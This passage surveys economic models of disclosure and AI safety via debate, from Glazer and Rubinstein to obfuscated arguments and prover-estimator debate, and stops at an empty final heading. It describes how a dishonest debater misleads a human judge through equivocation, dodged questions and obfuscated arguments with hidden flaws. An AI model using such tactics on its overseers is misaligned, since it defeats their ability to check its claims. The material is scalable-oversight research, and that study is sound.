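Whatever its rival does, each company gets more patients by revealing nothing. If it revealed everything while its rival revealed nothing, four in five of the less demanding patients would learn that its drug was poor for them and switch to the rival's untested drug. So neither company reveals anything and each gets 25% of patients, although each would get 34% if they agreed to reveal everything. Their silence is not evidence of a flaw, because they choose silence before they know how well the drugs work.

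The result changes if each company can also reveal how effective the other's drug is. Each would then gain by exposing its rival, and full revelation would be an equilibrium.

Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version of this result for speakers who start with no private information and choose simultaneously what to reveal. Suppose each speaker can always add enough information by herself to bring about any more informative outcome that the group could produce together. Then competition never produces a less informative outcome than collusion, whatever the speakers want. Without this condition, competition can produce a less informative outcome for some preferences. A company that can test only its own drug does not meet the condition.

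In another of their examples, every firm wants the public to know two facts but would rather the public knew neither than only one. If each firm can reveal just one fact, all of them staying silent is an equilibrium, because no firm wants to be the only one to speak. Similarly, two critics might each hold half the proof of a flaw and keep quiet because neither half would convince anyone.

The theorem also assumes that getting information takes no effort or money. When it does, critics who all want a flaw exposed may leave the search to one another. Two independent critics who each expose 70% of flaws would together expose 91%, but if one relies on the other, only 70% are exposed, and the buyer may not know it. A reward for winning the argument can give critics a reason to search. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 1999 paper by Dewatripont and Tirole, who found that when nobody can observe how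 hard investigators work, it is better to employ two advocates with opposed interests than one unbiased investigator.

Speakers who take turns may also stay silent because a disclosure can provoke others to disclose more. A dealer may decide not to mention the fault in an owner's gearbox if he knows she could expose faults in his own cars.

### When either side can lie at a cost

So far, the critic could stay silent but not lie. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari 2023) studies two speakers who know the truth, want opposite decisions, and can lie but lose more the bigger the lie. There are still equilibria in which the listener always decides correctly, but Vaccari argues that they depend on implausible beliefs.

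Suppose the quality of a product can be any number, positive or negative, and a buyer wants it only if its quality is at least zero. The owner always wants her to buy it, and a rival never wants her to. Each of them gains 1 if she makes the decision they prefer, and loses an amount equal to the distance between their report and the true quality.

In one equilibrium, the rival always reports the true quality. The owner does too, except that she claims 1 when the quality is between 0 and 1. The buyer buys only if the owner claims at least 1. If the quality were below 0, such a claim would cost the owner more than the sale was worth, so the buyer never makes a mistake.

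But if the quality is 0.25, the owner has to spend 0.75 on exaggeration. Suppose she tells the truth instead, so that both speakers report 0.25. She would keep exaggerating only if the buyer would refuse the product after these reports, even though two people with opposite interests had both said it was worth buying. To refuse, the buyer would have to believe that both speakers had abandoned their usual behaviour at once, and that the rival had paid to tell a lie that could only hurt him.

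A more reasonable buyer would assume that only the owner had changed her behaviour. The buyer would then buy the product, so the owner would have no reason to exaggerate and the equilibrium would collapse. Vaccari proves that no equilibrium in which the listener always decides correctly survives this test. Nor does any survive a small chance that the listener mishears a report.

The equilibrium that survives in this example is much less informative. If the quality is 0.25, each speaker tells the truth half the time. The other half of the time, the owner claims something between 0.25 and 0.75, and the rival something between −0.75 and −0.25. The buyer goes by the average of the two reports, and so wrongly refuses the product three times in eight. Both speakers are certain to tell the truth only when the quality is more than 0.5 away from zero, because a lie big enough to change her mind would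 then cost too much.

The objection applies only to speakers who can lie. Vaccari accepts that competition between well-informed opponents brings out the truth when they cannot lie. The objection also depends on the buyer having only two options. Vaccari notes that Emons and Fluet found a robust equilibrium with full revelation in a model where the decision could be any number.

### A debate with five facts and two arguments

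Even if both sides know everything and nobody can lie, a listener may not have time to hear all the evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a question with five aspects, each of which supports one of two debaters. The listener wants to side with the debater who has at least three aspects in his favour. Both debaters know which of them each aspect supports, but each can raise only aspects that support him, and the listener has time for only two arguments. There are 32 possible cases, and they give all mistakes equal weight.

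| Format | Cases misjudged under the best rule |
|---|---|
| One debater gives two arguments | 4 |
| Each gives one argument at the same time | 5 on average |
| One debater gives an argument and the other replies | 3 |

The best rule for a single speaker is the one that required two supporters of the same sex from a group of three women and two men. A debate does better only if the second debater can hear the first argument before he chooses his own. The listener also has to be particular about what counts as an answer:

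| The first debater proves | The second debater wins only by proving |
|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Aspect 2 |
| Aspect 2 | Aspect 3 or 5 |
| Aspect 3 | Aspect 4 |
| Aspect 4 | Aspect 2 or 5 |
| Aspect 5 | Aspect 1 or 4 |

The first debater wins wrongly if only aspects 1 and 2, or only aspects 3 and 4, are in his favour. He loses wrongly if only aspects 1, 3 and 5 are in his favour, because the second debater can then answer any of them. The rule gets the other 29 cases right.

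Aspect 2 counts as an answer to aspect 1 but aspect 3 does not, even though all five aspects carry equal weight. This is because, if the second debater replies to aspect 1 with aspect 3, the listener can infer that he was unable to prove aspect 2. Aspects 1 and 2 must then both favour the first debater. He needs only one of aspects 4 and 5 for a majority, so there is a 75% chance that he is right.

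If the second debater proves aspect 2 instead, that chance is only 20%. The listener knows that the first debater would have chosen an argument his opponent could not answer if he had one. Only five cases fit both this and the arguments she has heard, and the second debater has a majority in just one of them. His failure to answer in kind therefore works as an admission, even though his argument is true and relevant.

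Under this rule, aspect 1 does not answer aspect 3 either, so whichever of the two the first debater raises beats the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains such a pair, so a listener who judged arguments only by their individual strength could not be using an optimal rule.

They suspected that people already judge replies in this way, and put informal questions to students at Tel Aviv University. In one, an opponent has shown that education has got worse in Bangkok, and the student can reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. The third question was about which of two television channels had better programmes. Of 58 students, 69% thought that a report on Tuesday's programmes was better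 answered with a report on Wednesday's than with one on Thursday's.

One might expect neighbouring cities to have similar schools, but there is less reason to expect Tuesday's programmes to be more like Wednesday's than Thursday's. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that a debater who skips Wednesday seems to admit that it supports the other side. They say this intuition needs more experimental research. The students chose what to say rather than judging what others had said, so their answers show only what they expected to be persuasive.

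Real listeners are unlikely to use a rule as intricate as the best debate rule. In the five-city example, a natural rule would require a debater to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the region. This rule leads to the wrong decision in seven cases, compared with four under the best rule for a single speaker. If the listener does not commit to a rule in advance, the best debate rule can still be an equilibrium. But so can a simpler pattern in which each debater raises the next aspect that favours him, which also leads to seven wrong decisions.

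Glazer and Rubinstein mention another format, in which the listener never makes a mistake. The claimant speaks first and lists three aspects that he says are in his favour. The critic wins if he can prove that one of them is not. A claimant with a majority of aspects in his favour can list three true claims. Without a majority, he has to include a false one, which the critic will expose. The listener has to check only one piece of evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein set this format aside because it lets the claimant make claims without proving them, and they wanted to study how debaters counter each other's arguments.

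It also relies entirely on the critic. If he can expose a false list only with probability d, the listener will misjudge 16(1 − d) of the 32 cases on average, because a claimant without a majority has nothing to lose by bluffing. When d is 0.9, that is 1.6 cases, about half as many as under the best rule for an argument and a reply when both debaters know everything. But if d is below 0.75, she will misjudge more than four, and would do better to ask the claimant for two proofs and not use the critic.

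## AI debate and flaws that neither debater can find

Glazer and Rubinstein set aside a format in which a claimant lists three facts and a critic tries to disprove one. That format resembles a proposal for training AI systems. Developers often train a system on people's ratings of its answers, but this works badly when people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a human judge.

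Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The system arguing for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather, because neither system chose to argue about them.

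### Checking a count by disputing half of it

A debate can settle questions that would take the judge far too long to answer alone. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose a claimant says there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The claimant must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two figures have to add up to 170. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of the claimant's figures must be wrong. If the claimant says 95 and 75, the critic disputes the 75.

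The claimant then has to split the upper half in the same way. After about ten rounds, the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. She has done a few additions and one test instead of 1,000 tests. About 330 rounds would be enough even for a count of all primes with up to 100 digits.

Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, has a general version of this result. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. They then ask what this algorithm can decide with different amounts of help.

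| Help the judge receives | Problems it can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Those it can solve in polynomial time (P) |
| One adviser who offers a proof | Those where it can check a proof in polynomial time (NP) |
| Two debaters who take a polynomial number of turns | Those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE) |

Counting primes is in PSPACE because a program can test the numbers one by one and only has to store the current number and the running total.

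The proof treats a debate as a game. The claimant should win if it can make an opening statement that leaves it with an answer to whatever the critic replies, and so on until the judge can decide. By a standard theorem, every PSPACE problem can be put in this form. The judge sees only one line of play, like a beginner who watches two experts play Go and counts the score at the end. The beginner learns who played better without understanding the moves, because each expert would have punished the other's mistakes.

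The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. A critic has to know which half of the range contains the wrong count, and with 100-digit numbers it may have no practical way to find out. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### When an undisputed claim counts as true

When the critic disputes the count of 75 primes in the upper half, the judge treats the undisputed count of 95 in the lower half as conceded and never checks it.

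Irving and colleagues state this reading of silence explicitly when they describe a debate game for people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to a judge who cannot see the photograph. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows that it is not, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he does not reveal it, his silence "is an admission that Alice is telling the truth".

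In competitive debating, a team can lose points for leaving an argument unanswered, but a critic in an AI debate can win by exposing a single mistake. A critic who sees five false claims therefore needs to dispute only one. If the judge finds that claim false, she learns nothing about the others, but if she finds it true, she can infer that the others are true too, because a critic who knew of a false claim would have disputed that one instead.

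That inference borrows the six premises of the unravelling argument and applies them to the critic:

| Premise of unravelling | Counterpart in a debate |
|---|---|
| The speaker knows the truth. | The critic can locate a false claim if there is one. |
| The speaker can prove the truth and cannot fake it. | The judge can check the last claim, and debaters cannot forge what they show her. |
| Disclosure costs nothing. | The critic loses nothing by pointing to the false claim. |
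| The speaker wants the listener to think better of her. | The critic wins only if the claimant loses. |
| The listener responds to every improvement in her belief. | One exposed falsehood costs the claimant the debate. |
| The listener reads silence sceptically. | The judge treats an undisputed claim as true. |

The rules of a debate can largely secure the last four. Whether the judge can check the final claim depends on her and on the question. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden, and that a judge may reject a sound argument because it contradicts what she already believes.

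A small image experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how limits on what debaters can prove affect a debate. The judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of the images. The liar did best when it claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers think this is because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest debater could not point to a gap where an 8 would have a line.

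No rule can ensure that the critic can find the flaw. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Two copies of the same system would be equally strong, but both may be unable to find the same mistake.

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes Milgrom's work on disclosure among the ideas that might help explain what strategic AI systems will reveal. One of its questions is under what assumptions debate fails.

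### Debates between people

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people in place of AI systems. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky puzzles. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level in the container rises, falls or stays the same. One debater honestly defended the right answer, the other defended a wrong one, and a non-expert judge had to decide between them. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes on a debate.

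Their early debates had few rules and did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters had several effective tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to deal with each one. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list these changes, including the following:

| Trick | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering the debate away from a weak point | Each side lists its claims, and the next round is about one disputed claim. |
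| Making true claims that together give a false impression | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer. |
| Using a phrase in two different senses | The opponent can question a copy of the debater from the time of the statement. |
| Returning to the same dispute again and again | A debater has to give up part of its score to choose the next dispute. |

The researchers developed the questioning of copies, which they call cross-examination, after debates about an iceberg with air inside it. A dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement would increase when the air escaped, so water would spill over. The first step is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but the second is true only if it means the ice and the air together. When the honest debater attacked either step, the dishonest one could switch to the meaning that made it true. A copy that does not know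 which step is under attack cannot choose its answer this way. People cannot be copied, so the researchers proposed having a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answer instead.

Barnes and colleagues also had to tell judges how to interpret silence. If a debate ended with no objection in dispute, the judge was to assume that there were no other obvious objections she would have accepted, and that she would probably have accepted the objections a debater had conceded. The researchers were fairly sure that this rule was wrong. What silence means depends on when debaters choose to object, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer from silence.

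Suppose an honest debater faces a false objection. She will concede it if conceding leaves her with an 85% chance of winning and contesting it leaves her with only 80%. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning will raise any objection that gives him a better chance, whether or not he believes it. So conceding or raising an objection does not necessarily show that a debater believes it.

### A mistake that nobody can locate

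Barnes and Christiano found that, even under the new rules, a dishonest debater could often give an argument that was certainly wrong somewhere, but in which neither side could find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument. Only a few of its steps are faulty, and it has so many steps that a random search would probably miss the faulty ones.

Barnes found an early case while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Bernoulli's principle, which says that a fluid's pressure falls where it flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. She was confident that without friction both would squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the honest debater, she could not say what was wrong with the Bernoulli argument.

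The judge might still choose the right answer because she finds the point about perpetual motion more convincing. But debate is supposed to reduce the dispute to one small claim she can check, so that she doesn't have to weigh two large arguments on a subject she doesn't understand. To do that, the honest debater has to know where to look.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The debaters argue about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says it does. She uses a test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, and offers a proof that the test is reliable.

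The dishonest debater says that it has none. In a slightly tidied version of the example, he considers only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, since any number that is not prime has a prime factor in that range. He picks a number X within the range and makes two claims:

1. There is no prime factor up to X.
2. There is no prime factor between X and the square root.

Exactly one of the two primes lies below the square root, so exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this from her test, but she can't use the test to identify the false claim. If she could always identify it, she could keep halving the range and find the factor in about 1,000 rounds. Nobody knew a practical way to factor a number of this size when Barnes and Christiano wrote.

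She therefore has to guess. If each half was equally likely to contain the factor, the chance that it is still in the disputed range after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. By the time the range is small enough for the judge to check, it almost certainly contains no factor, so the judge finds the last claim true and the dishonest debater wins.

The dishonest debater can also attack the honest proof in the same words the honest debater uses against his argument, saying that one of its steps must be wrong but he does not know which. Every step the judge checks in the honest proof will be correct, but so will almost every step the judge checks in the dishonest one.

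The physics debates had the same difficulty. Even honest arguments were long, and a mistake in any step could ruin them. Barnes and Christiano describe two arguments that had about 30 steps with less than half written out. On the final claims, the biggest disagreement was between a probability of about 100% and one of 96%. If 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which they think is probably too much to ask.

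Barnes and Christiano report that obfuscated arguments seemed possible for every physics question they were studying. This is evidence of a recurring weakness, but it does not show how often judges would be fooled. The researchers had chosen quick trials among themselves over statistical comparisons. Others had already pointed out that debate could fail when perfect play was too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that people could often create this problem using ordinary language.

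The finding undermines the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. UK AISI concludes that honesty can be "intractably harder than deception" in some debate games. Barnes and Christiano also give up the hope raised by the PSPACE theorem. They write that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computing, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. Each of these conclusions has a complete proof of manageable length, which the judge could verify using random checks. There is little need for a debate if the debaters can write out the whole argument and a computer can check every step.

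### Should the critic have found the flaw?

The problem of obfuscated arguments also depends on what the judge can infer from silence. It arises only if an honest debater with a sound argument cannot convince the judge that her opponent could be expected to point out any flaw in it. If she can, his failure to point one out is evidence that her argument is sound. The judge could then hold every claimant to the same standard, and a claimant with an obfuscated argument would fail to meet it.

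In the earlier formula, how much a critic's silence lowers the chance of a flaw depends on his ability to find one. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a 50% chance of containing a flaw. If the critic would find and show an existing flaw 90% of the time, his silence lowers that chance to 9%. But if there is at most one faulty step and he can only pick a step at random, he would find it one time in 1,000, and his silence lowers the chance only to 49.97%. In both cases, the judge sees only a long argument in which nobody has shown a mistake.

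The judge cannot solve this by using the critic's average success rate. Suppose critics find 90% of flaws in ordinary arguments but almost none in obfuscated ones. A dishonest claimant who can choose between the two will choose an obfuscated argument. The judge therefore needs the critic's success rate on the arguments that dishonest claimants prefer, which may be close to zero.

Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why the honest debater may be unable to convince the judge. The critic may be unable to find flaws in arguments of this kind, the honest debater may not know whether the critic could find them, or she may know but be unable to explain why. For example, an experienced physicist may sense that one way of setting up a problem is easy to check and that another will hide mistakes. If that sense comes from years of solving problems, she may have no argument for it that a layperson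 could follow.

The honest debater can sometimes explain why she cannot find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano do not think RSA-2048 would be a problem in a real debate, because the honest debater could point out that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. A critic's failure to find a factor is therefore almost no evidence that the number is prime, though failure to find a mistake in the proof would be some evidence that the proof is sound.

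The judge can also expect a critic to find a flaw if the argument is short enough for the critic to check every step, or if it could only be wrong by containing many flaws. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second kind, in which a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose the claimant lists two-thirds of the papers as meeting that standard. If the claim is false, at most half of all the papers meet it, so at least a quarter of those on the list do not. A critic who picks ten papers from the list at random has at least a 94% chance of finding one that fails. If he finds none, a 50% chance that the claim is false falls to about 5%.

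The judge can work this out without knowing anything about the subject of the papers. But if the claimant says only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper among the 50 would overturn the claim, and the critic may have to check them all. Finding no mistake in ten of them would then mean much less.

Another approach is to test whether anyone can solve the kind of problem on which the argument depends. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) propose letting the critic challenge the claimant with related problems that she has built so that she knows the answers. In the RSA-2048 debate, for example, the critic could multiply two large primes of her own and ask the claimant which part of the range contains the smaller one. If he could not say, the judge would have reason to doubt that either debater could locate a factor of RSA-2048. Brown-Cohen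 and Irving report that the idea works in some examples and fails in others. It would presumably be harder to use in physics, where a critic may have no easy way to create a comparable problem with a known answer.

When the judge cannot tell whether the critic should have found a flaw, his failure to find one can mislead her however she interprets it. If she takes it as a concession, dishonest claimants can win with obfuscated arguments. If she lets him win by insisting there must be a mistake somewhere, dishonest critics can defeat any long argument, including a correct one. Barnes and Christiano had no solution in 2020, and they believed many important decisions could not be justified by arguments small or robust enough to avoid the problem.

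## Debate rules that change who loses when no flaw is found

Every debate needs a rule for what happens when nobody can point to a flaw. In the original proposal, the critic loses because an undisputed claim counts as true, so a dishonest claimant can win with an obfuscated argument. Some later protocols stop claimants from using such arguments, and others make the claimant lose when neither side can locate the mistake.

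### Making the claimant write out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) keeps the old rule that an unchallenged argument wins, but the claimant has to write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The critic may then name one step she says is wrong, together with the earlier steps it relies on. The judge checks only that step. The claimant wins if the step is correct or if the critic names none.

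An honest critic can now check every step, because she needs to do only about as much work as it takes to carry out the argument, even if the dishonest claimant has unlimited computing power. Suppose an argument has 1,000 written steps and a 50% chance of containing a flaw. If a critic reads every step and would recognise a faulty one 95% of the time, her silence lowers that chance to about 5%.

Under this rule, the dishonest claimant in the RSA-2048 debate would have to show that each number up to the square root of RSA-2048 does not divide it, which would take more than 10^300 divisions. The honest side could write out its test in a few thousand multiplications.

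Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust debaters with limited computing power only on questions with a complete proof of manageable length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that limit, but their protocol still saves a great deal of human time when the steps need human judgement. In their example, an AI system drafts a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would have to judge only a few sentences, whatever the contract's length. After training, no person takes part, and users trust the claimant's answer unless the critic points out a flaw.

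The drawback is that a claimant who knows the right answer cannot defend it without a complete argument that people could check. A programmer, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The protocol also assumes that debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate AI systems' abilities.

People also disagree, so a second version of the protocol lets the claimant state what fraction of them would accept a step. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, he might leave out one study and say that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic disputes this, human raters vote, and the claimant wins if the result is close enough to three-quarters.

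This version works only if small errors in such estimates cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. One wrong answer among 1,000 people barely changes their average answer, but it changes whether the number who said yes is odd or even. The number of ratings the judge needs does not depend on the length of the argument, but the published rules require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step even when the conclusion is no more sensitive than the individual judgements. These rules show what is possible in principle and would need much better constants to be usable.

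### Making the claimant answer the critic's doubts

Many arguments are too long to write out. For these, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the claimant expand only one branch of the argument, as in the original proposal. But the critic no longer has to choose the branch that contains the flaw. She only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

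1. The claimant answers the question, and the critic gives a probability that the answer is right.
2. The claimant says whether her probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The claimant picks one subclaim, and they return to the second step. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

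The claimant first receives a small reward that rises with the probability the critic assigned to his answer. After that, he gains only by exposing errors in the critic's probabilities. Suppose she gives a claim a 60% chance, he says this is too low, and her probabilities for the claim's parts then imply 80%. He gains in proportion to the 20-point difference. If they imply 50% instead, he loses in proportion to the 10-point difference. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces her new probabilities.

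In the RSA-2048 debate, the critic knows from her test that the number is not prime, so she gives the claimant's answer a probability of zero. The claimant splits the range in two and says neither half contains a factor. She replies that each statement has a 50% chance of being true and that exactly one of them is false. Her reply is consistent with her first answer, so he gains nothing by splitting the range.

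If he keeps halving the range, she keeps adjusting her probabilities. After ten rounds, she puts the probability that the remaining range contains no factor at 1,023 in 1,024. If he says this is too low, he is almost always right but gains only 1/1,024. Once in 1,024 times, the factor is there and he loses nearly 1, so on average he gains nothing. Under the original rules, he would almost certainly have won the debate with the same ten rounds.

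Neither debater knows where the factor is in either version. The critic wins the second version because the claimant has to show that her doubts are mistaken, and he can't.

### Why sound but delicate arguments lose

A dishonest critic can use the same defence against a true claim. Suppose the claim holds only if 100 steps are all correct, and they are. The critic can call the claim false, give each step a 99% chance of being correct, and say that exactly one is wrong but she does not know which. Whichever step the claimant picks, he can show only that her estimate for that step was off by one percentage point.

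The critic's task is harder if the claim rests on many pieces of evidence that support each other. Suppose 60 of 90 papers on a drug show that it works, and the claim is that most of the 90 do. To call this false, the critic has to hold that at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. The probabilities she gives those 60 papers of being right can then average at most 75%, so the claimant can find one on which she is off by at least 25 points.

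Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A smaller ρ means that errors in the subclaims affect the conclusion less. For the 60 papers, ρ is 4, because a 25% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certainly wrong. For the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100.

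The paper's 2025 version defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the mistake. The corrected definition, in the July 2026 revision, uses the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong.

With that definition, the protocol has two guarantees, which computer scientists call completeness and soundness. If d is the number of times the debaters break a claim into parts, they are:

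- **Completeness:** an honest claimant earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful the critic is. He must have a ρ-stable argument and know the answer to every subclaim.
- **Soundness:** against any claimant, some critic can hold his average reward to at most the share of questions he answers correctly times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. More computing by the critic makes the error smaller.

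If the error is negligible, a claimant who answers 80% of questions correctly can earn at most about 80% of the reward that an honest claimant is guaranteed. Training that increases the claimant's reward therefore pushes him towards correct answers.

Completeness needs stability. Suppose the debaters use rules meant for a ρ of 4 and break the claim up only once. An honest critic lets the claimant earn 1/16, or 0.0625. A dishonest critic who denies the claim about the papers withholds that reward but loses at least 0.25 when the judge checks the right paper. If she denies the chain of 100 steps, she withholds the same reward but loses only 0.01, so she does better by lying.

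Soundness does not require stability. A judge who sees only one branch of a delicate argument cannot tell a sound chain from one with a hidden flaw, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose to reject both. This prevents a dishonest claimant from winning with a delicate argument, but it also prevents an honest one from doing so. The honest claimant can still win if he finds one sturdier argument for the same conclusion. For example, a programmer could add overlapping tests, so that the code would probably be correct even if any one test proved little.

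The protocol in effect moves the burden of proof from the critic to the claimant. As in Shin's arbitration model, whether that makes sense depends on what each side could be expected to prove. Suppose half of all answers are wrong and no claimant can defend a wrong one. If honest claimants can defend 90% of right answers, a failed defence raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 50% to 91%. If they can defend only 20% of right answers, a failed defence raises that chance to only 56%.

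A proof usually depends on every line, so a lost debate would be poor evidence against a mathematical claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

For the soundness guarantee to hold, the critic must also assign a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. The proof's upper bound on the computing she needs grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim. One factor in that bound is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about 10^18 for twenty. The example of 90 papers explains stability well, but this theorem would be no practical help in a debate about all 90 at once.

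The proof shows that a good critic exists but doesn't give a way to find her. It starts with a critic who considers every combination equally likely, and corrects her whenever the claimant could distinguish her probabilities from the truth. The corrections require knowing the truth, so nobody can carry them out. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar critic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the critic several times for each update of the claimant, so that the claimant always learns against an opponent who has adapted to him.

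### Checking a random part of the argument

Li and colleagues replace the critic's probabilities with a random check. The claimant breaks his claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. The critic can object that the conclusion depends too delicately on the subclaims. If she is right, the claimant loses at once. Otherwise she picks a subclaim at random, and the debaters break that one up in the same way. After an agreed number of rounds, the judge checks the remaining claim, and the claimant wins if his answer is correct.

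Fractional block sensitivity measures how delicate an argument is. This quantity comes from the study of how many queries an algorithm must make, and it equals ρ. With 60 of 90 papers, it is 4, because a random pick from a false list exposes the claimant at least 1/4 of the time.

If 50 of 99 papers support a claim and one bad paper would overturn it, the sensitivity is 50, and the critic can't save work by checking papers at random. But if the limit on sensitivity is 4, she can object and win without checking any papers, even if all 50 are sound.

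The critic should check the more important subclaims more often, so that a liar gains nothing by choosing where to put the flaw. Suppose the conclusion requires one key experiment to be sound, in addition to the majority of papers. The sensitivity is then 5, and the critic should pick the experiment a fifth of the time and otherwise pick one of the 60 papers at random. If the experiment is flawed, she finds the flaw with probability 1/5. If 15 of the papers are false, she finds a false one with probability 4/5 × 1/4, which is also 1/5.

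The chance of catching a lie falls with each round, because the critic has to pick a false subclaim every time. With a sensitivity of at most ρ and d rounds, it is at least 1/ρ^d. For a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, this is 1/64. To have a 95% chance of catching the lie, the debaters must repeat the debate n times, where

1 − (63/64)^n = 0.95

This gives an n of about 190. If each claim had 90 subclaims, checking the whole argument would mean checking 729,000 final claims.

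If the claimant survives all 190 debates, a 50% chance that his answer is wrong falls to about 5%. The judge can work this out from the structure of the argument, without guessing how good the critic is at finding mistakes. The judge lacked that information when debaters used obfuscated arguments.

The calculation assumes that the judge never misjudges the final claim. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true final claims, an honest claimant would lose at least one of the 190 debates about 85% of the time. He would lose about two on average, compared with about five for a liar who was caught as rarely as the theorem allows. A single loss would then be weak evidence of lying, and it would take more debates to tell an honest claimant from a liar.

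Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Suppose an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ at every step, and no two of its final claims raise the same question. To reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, the judge and the critic together must then ask at least

(1 − 2ε)ρ^d

questions. With a sensitivity of 4, three rounds and a 5% risk of error, that is at least 58, so 190 is within a small factor of the best possible.

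The limit exists because a liar can put the false claims where questions are least likely to be asked. It applies even if the critic is honest and can see the whole argument. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be correct, the limit is 900 questions. The critic's own predictions of what a judge would say count toward the limit, so she cannot avoid it by doing the checking herself.

### Comparing the guarantees

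| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate | Random checks with an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wins if nobody can find the flaw | The claimant | The critic | The critic if the argument is too delicate, otherwise the claimant |
| What an honest claimant needs | A complete written argument | A stable argument and the answer to every subclaim | A stable argument and the answer to every subclaim |
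| Where the guarantee holds | On each question | On average over many questions | On each question, with enough repeated debates |
| The honest critic's strategy | The same against every claimant | Depends on the claimant | The same against every claimant |

In the third protocol, the claimant can win a single debate in which nobody finds the flaw. But the objection rule guarantees that repeated checks would probably have found it, so his wins are good evidence for his claims. Prover-estimator debate gives the judge less evidence about any one answer, because a system that is right on 99% of questions can earn nearly the full reward and still be wrong on the question that matters most.

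In prover-estimator debate, a critic's strategy may work well against one claimant and badly against the next, so developers have to keep retraining the critic. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

Their protocol handles the same class of arguments as prover-estimator debate and has the same main weakness, which is that an honest claimant loses if he has only a delicate argument. Li and colleagues suggest getting past this limit by using the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the claimant. Complexity theory also has stronger methods for checking a computer program when the checker can read its code, but Li and colleagues doubt that these could work for human judgement.

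### What a safety case would need from debate

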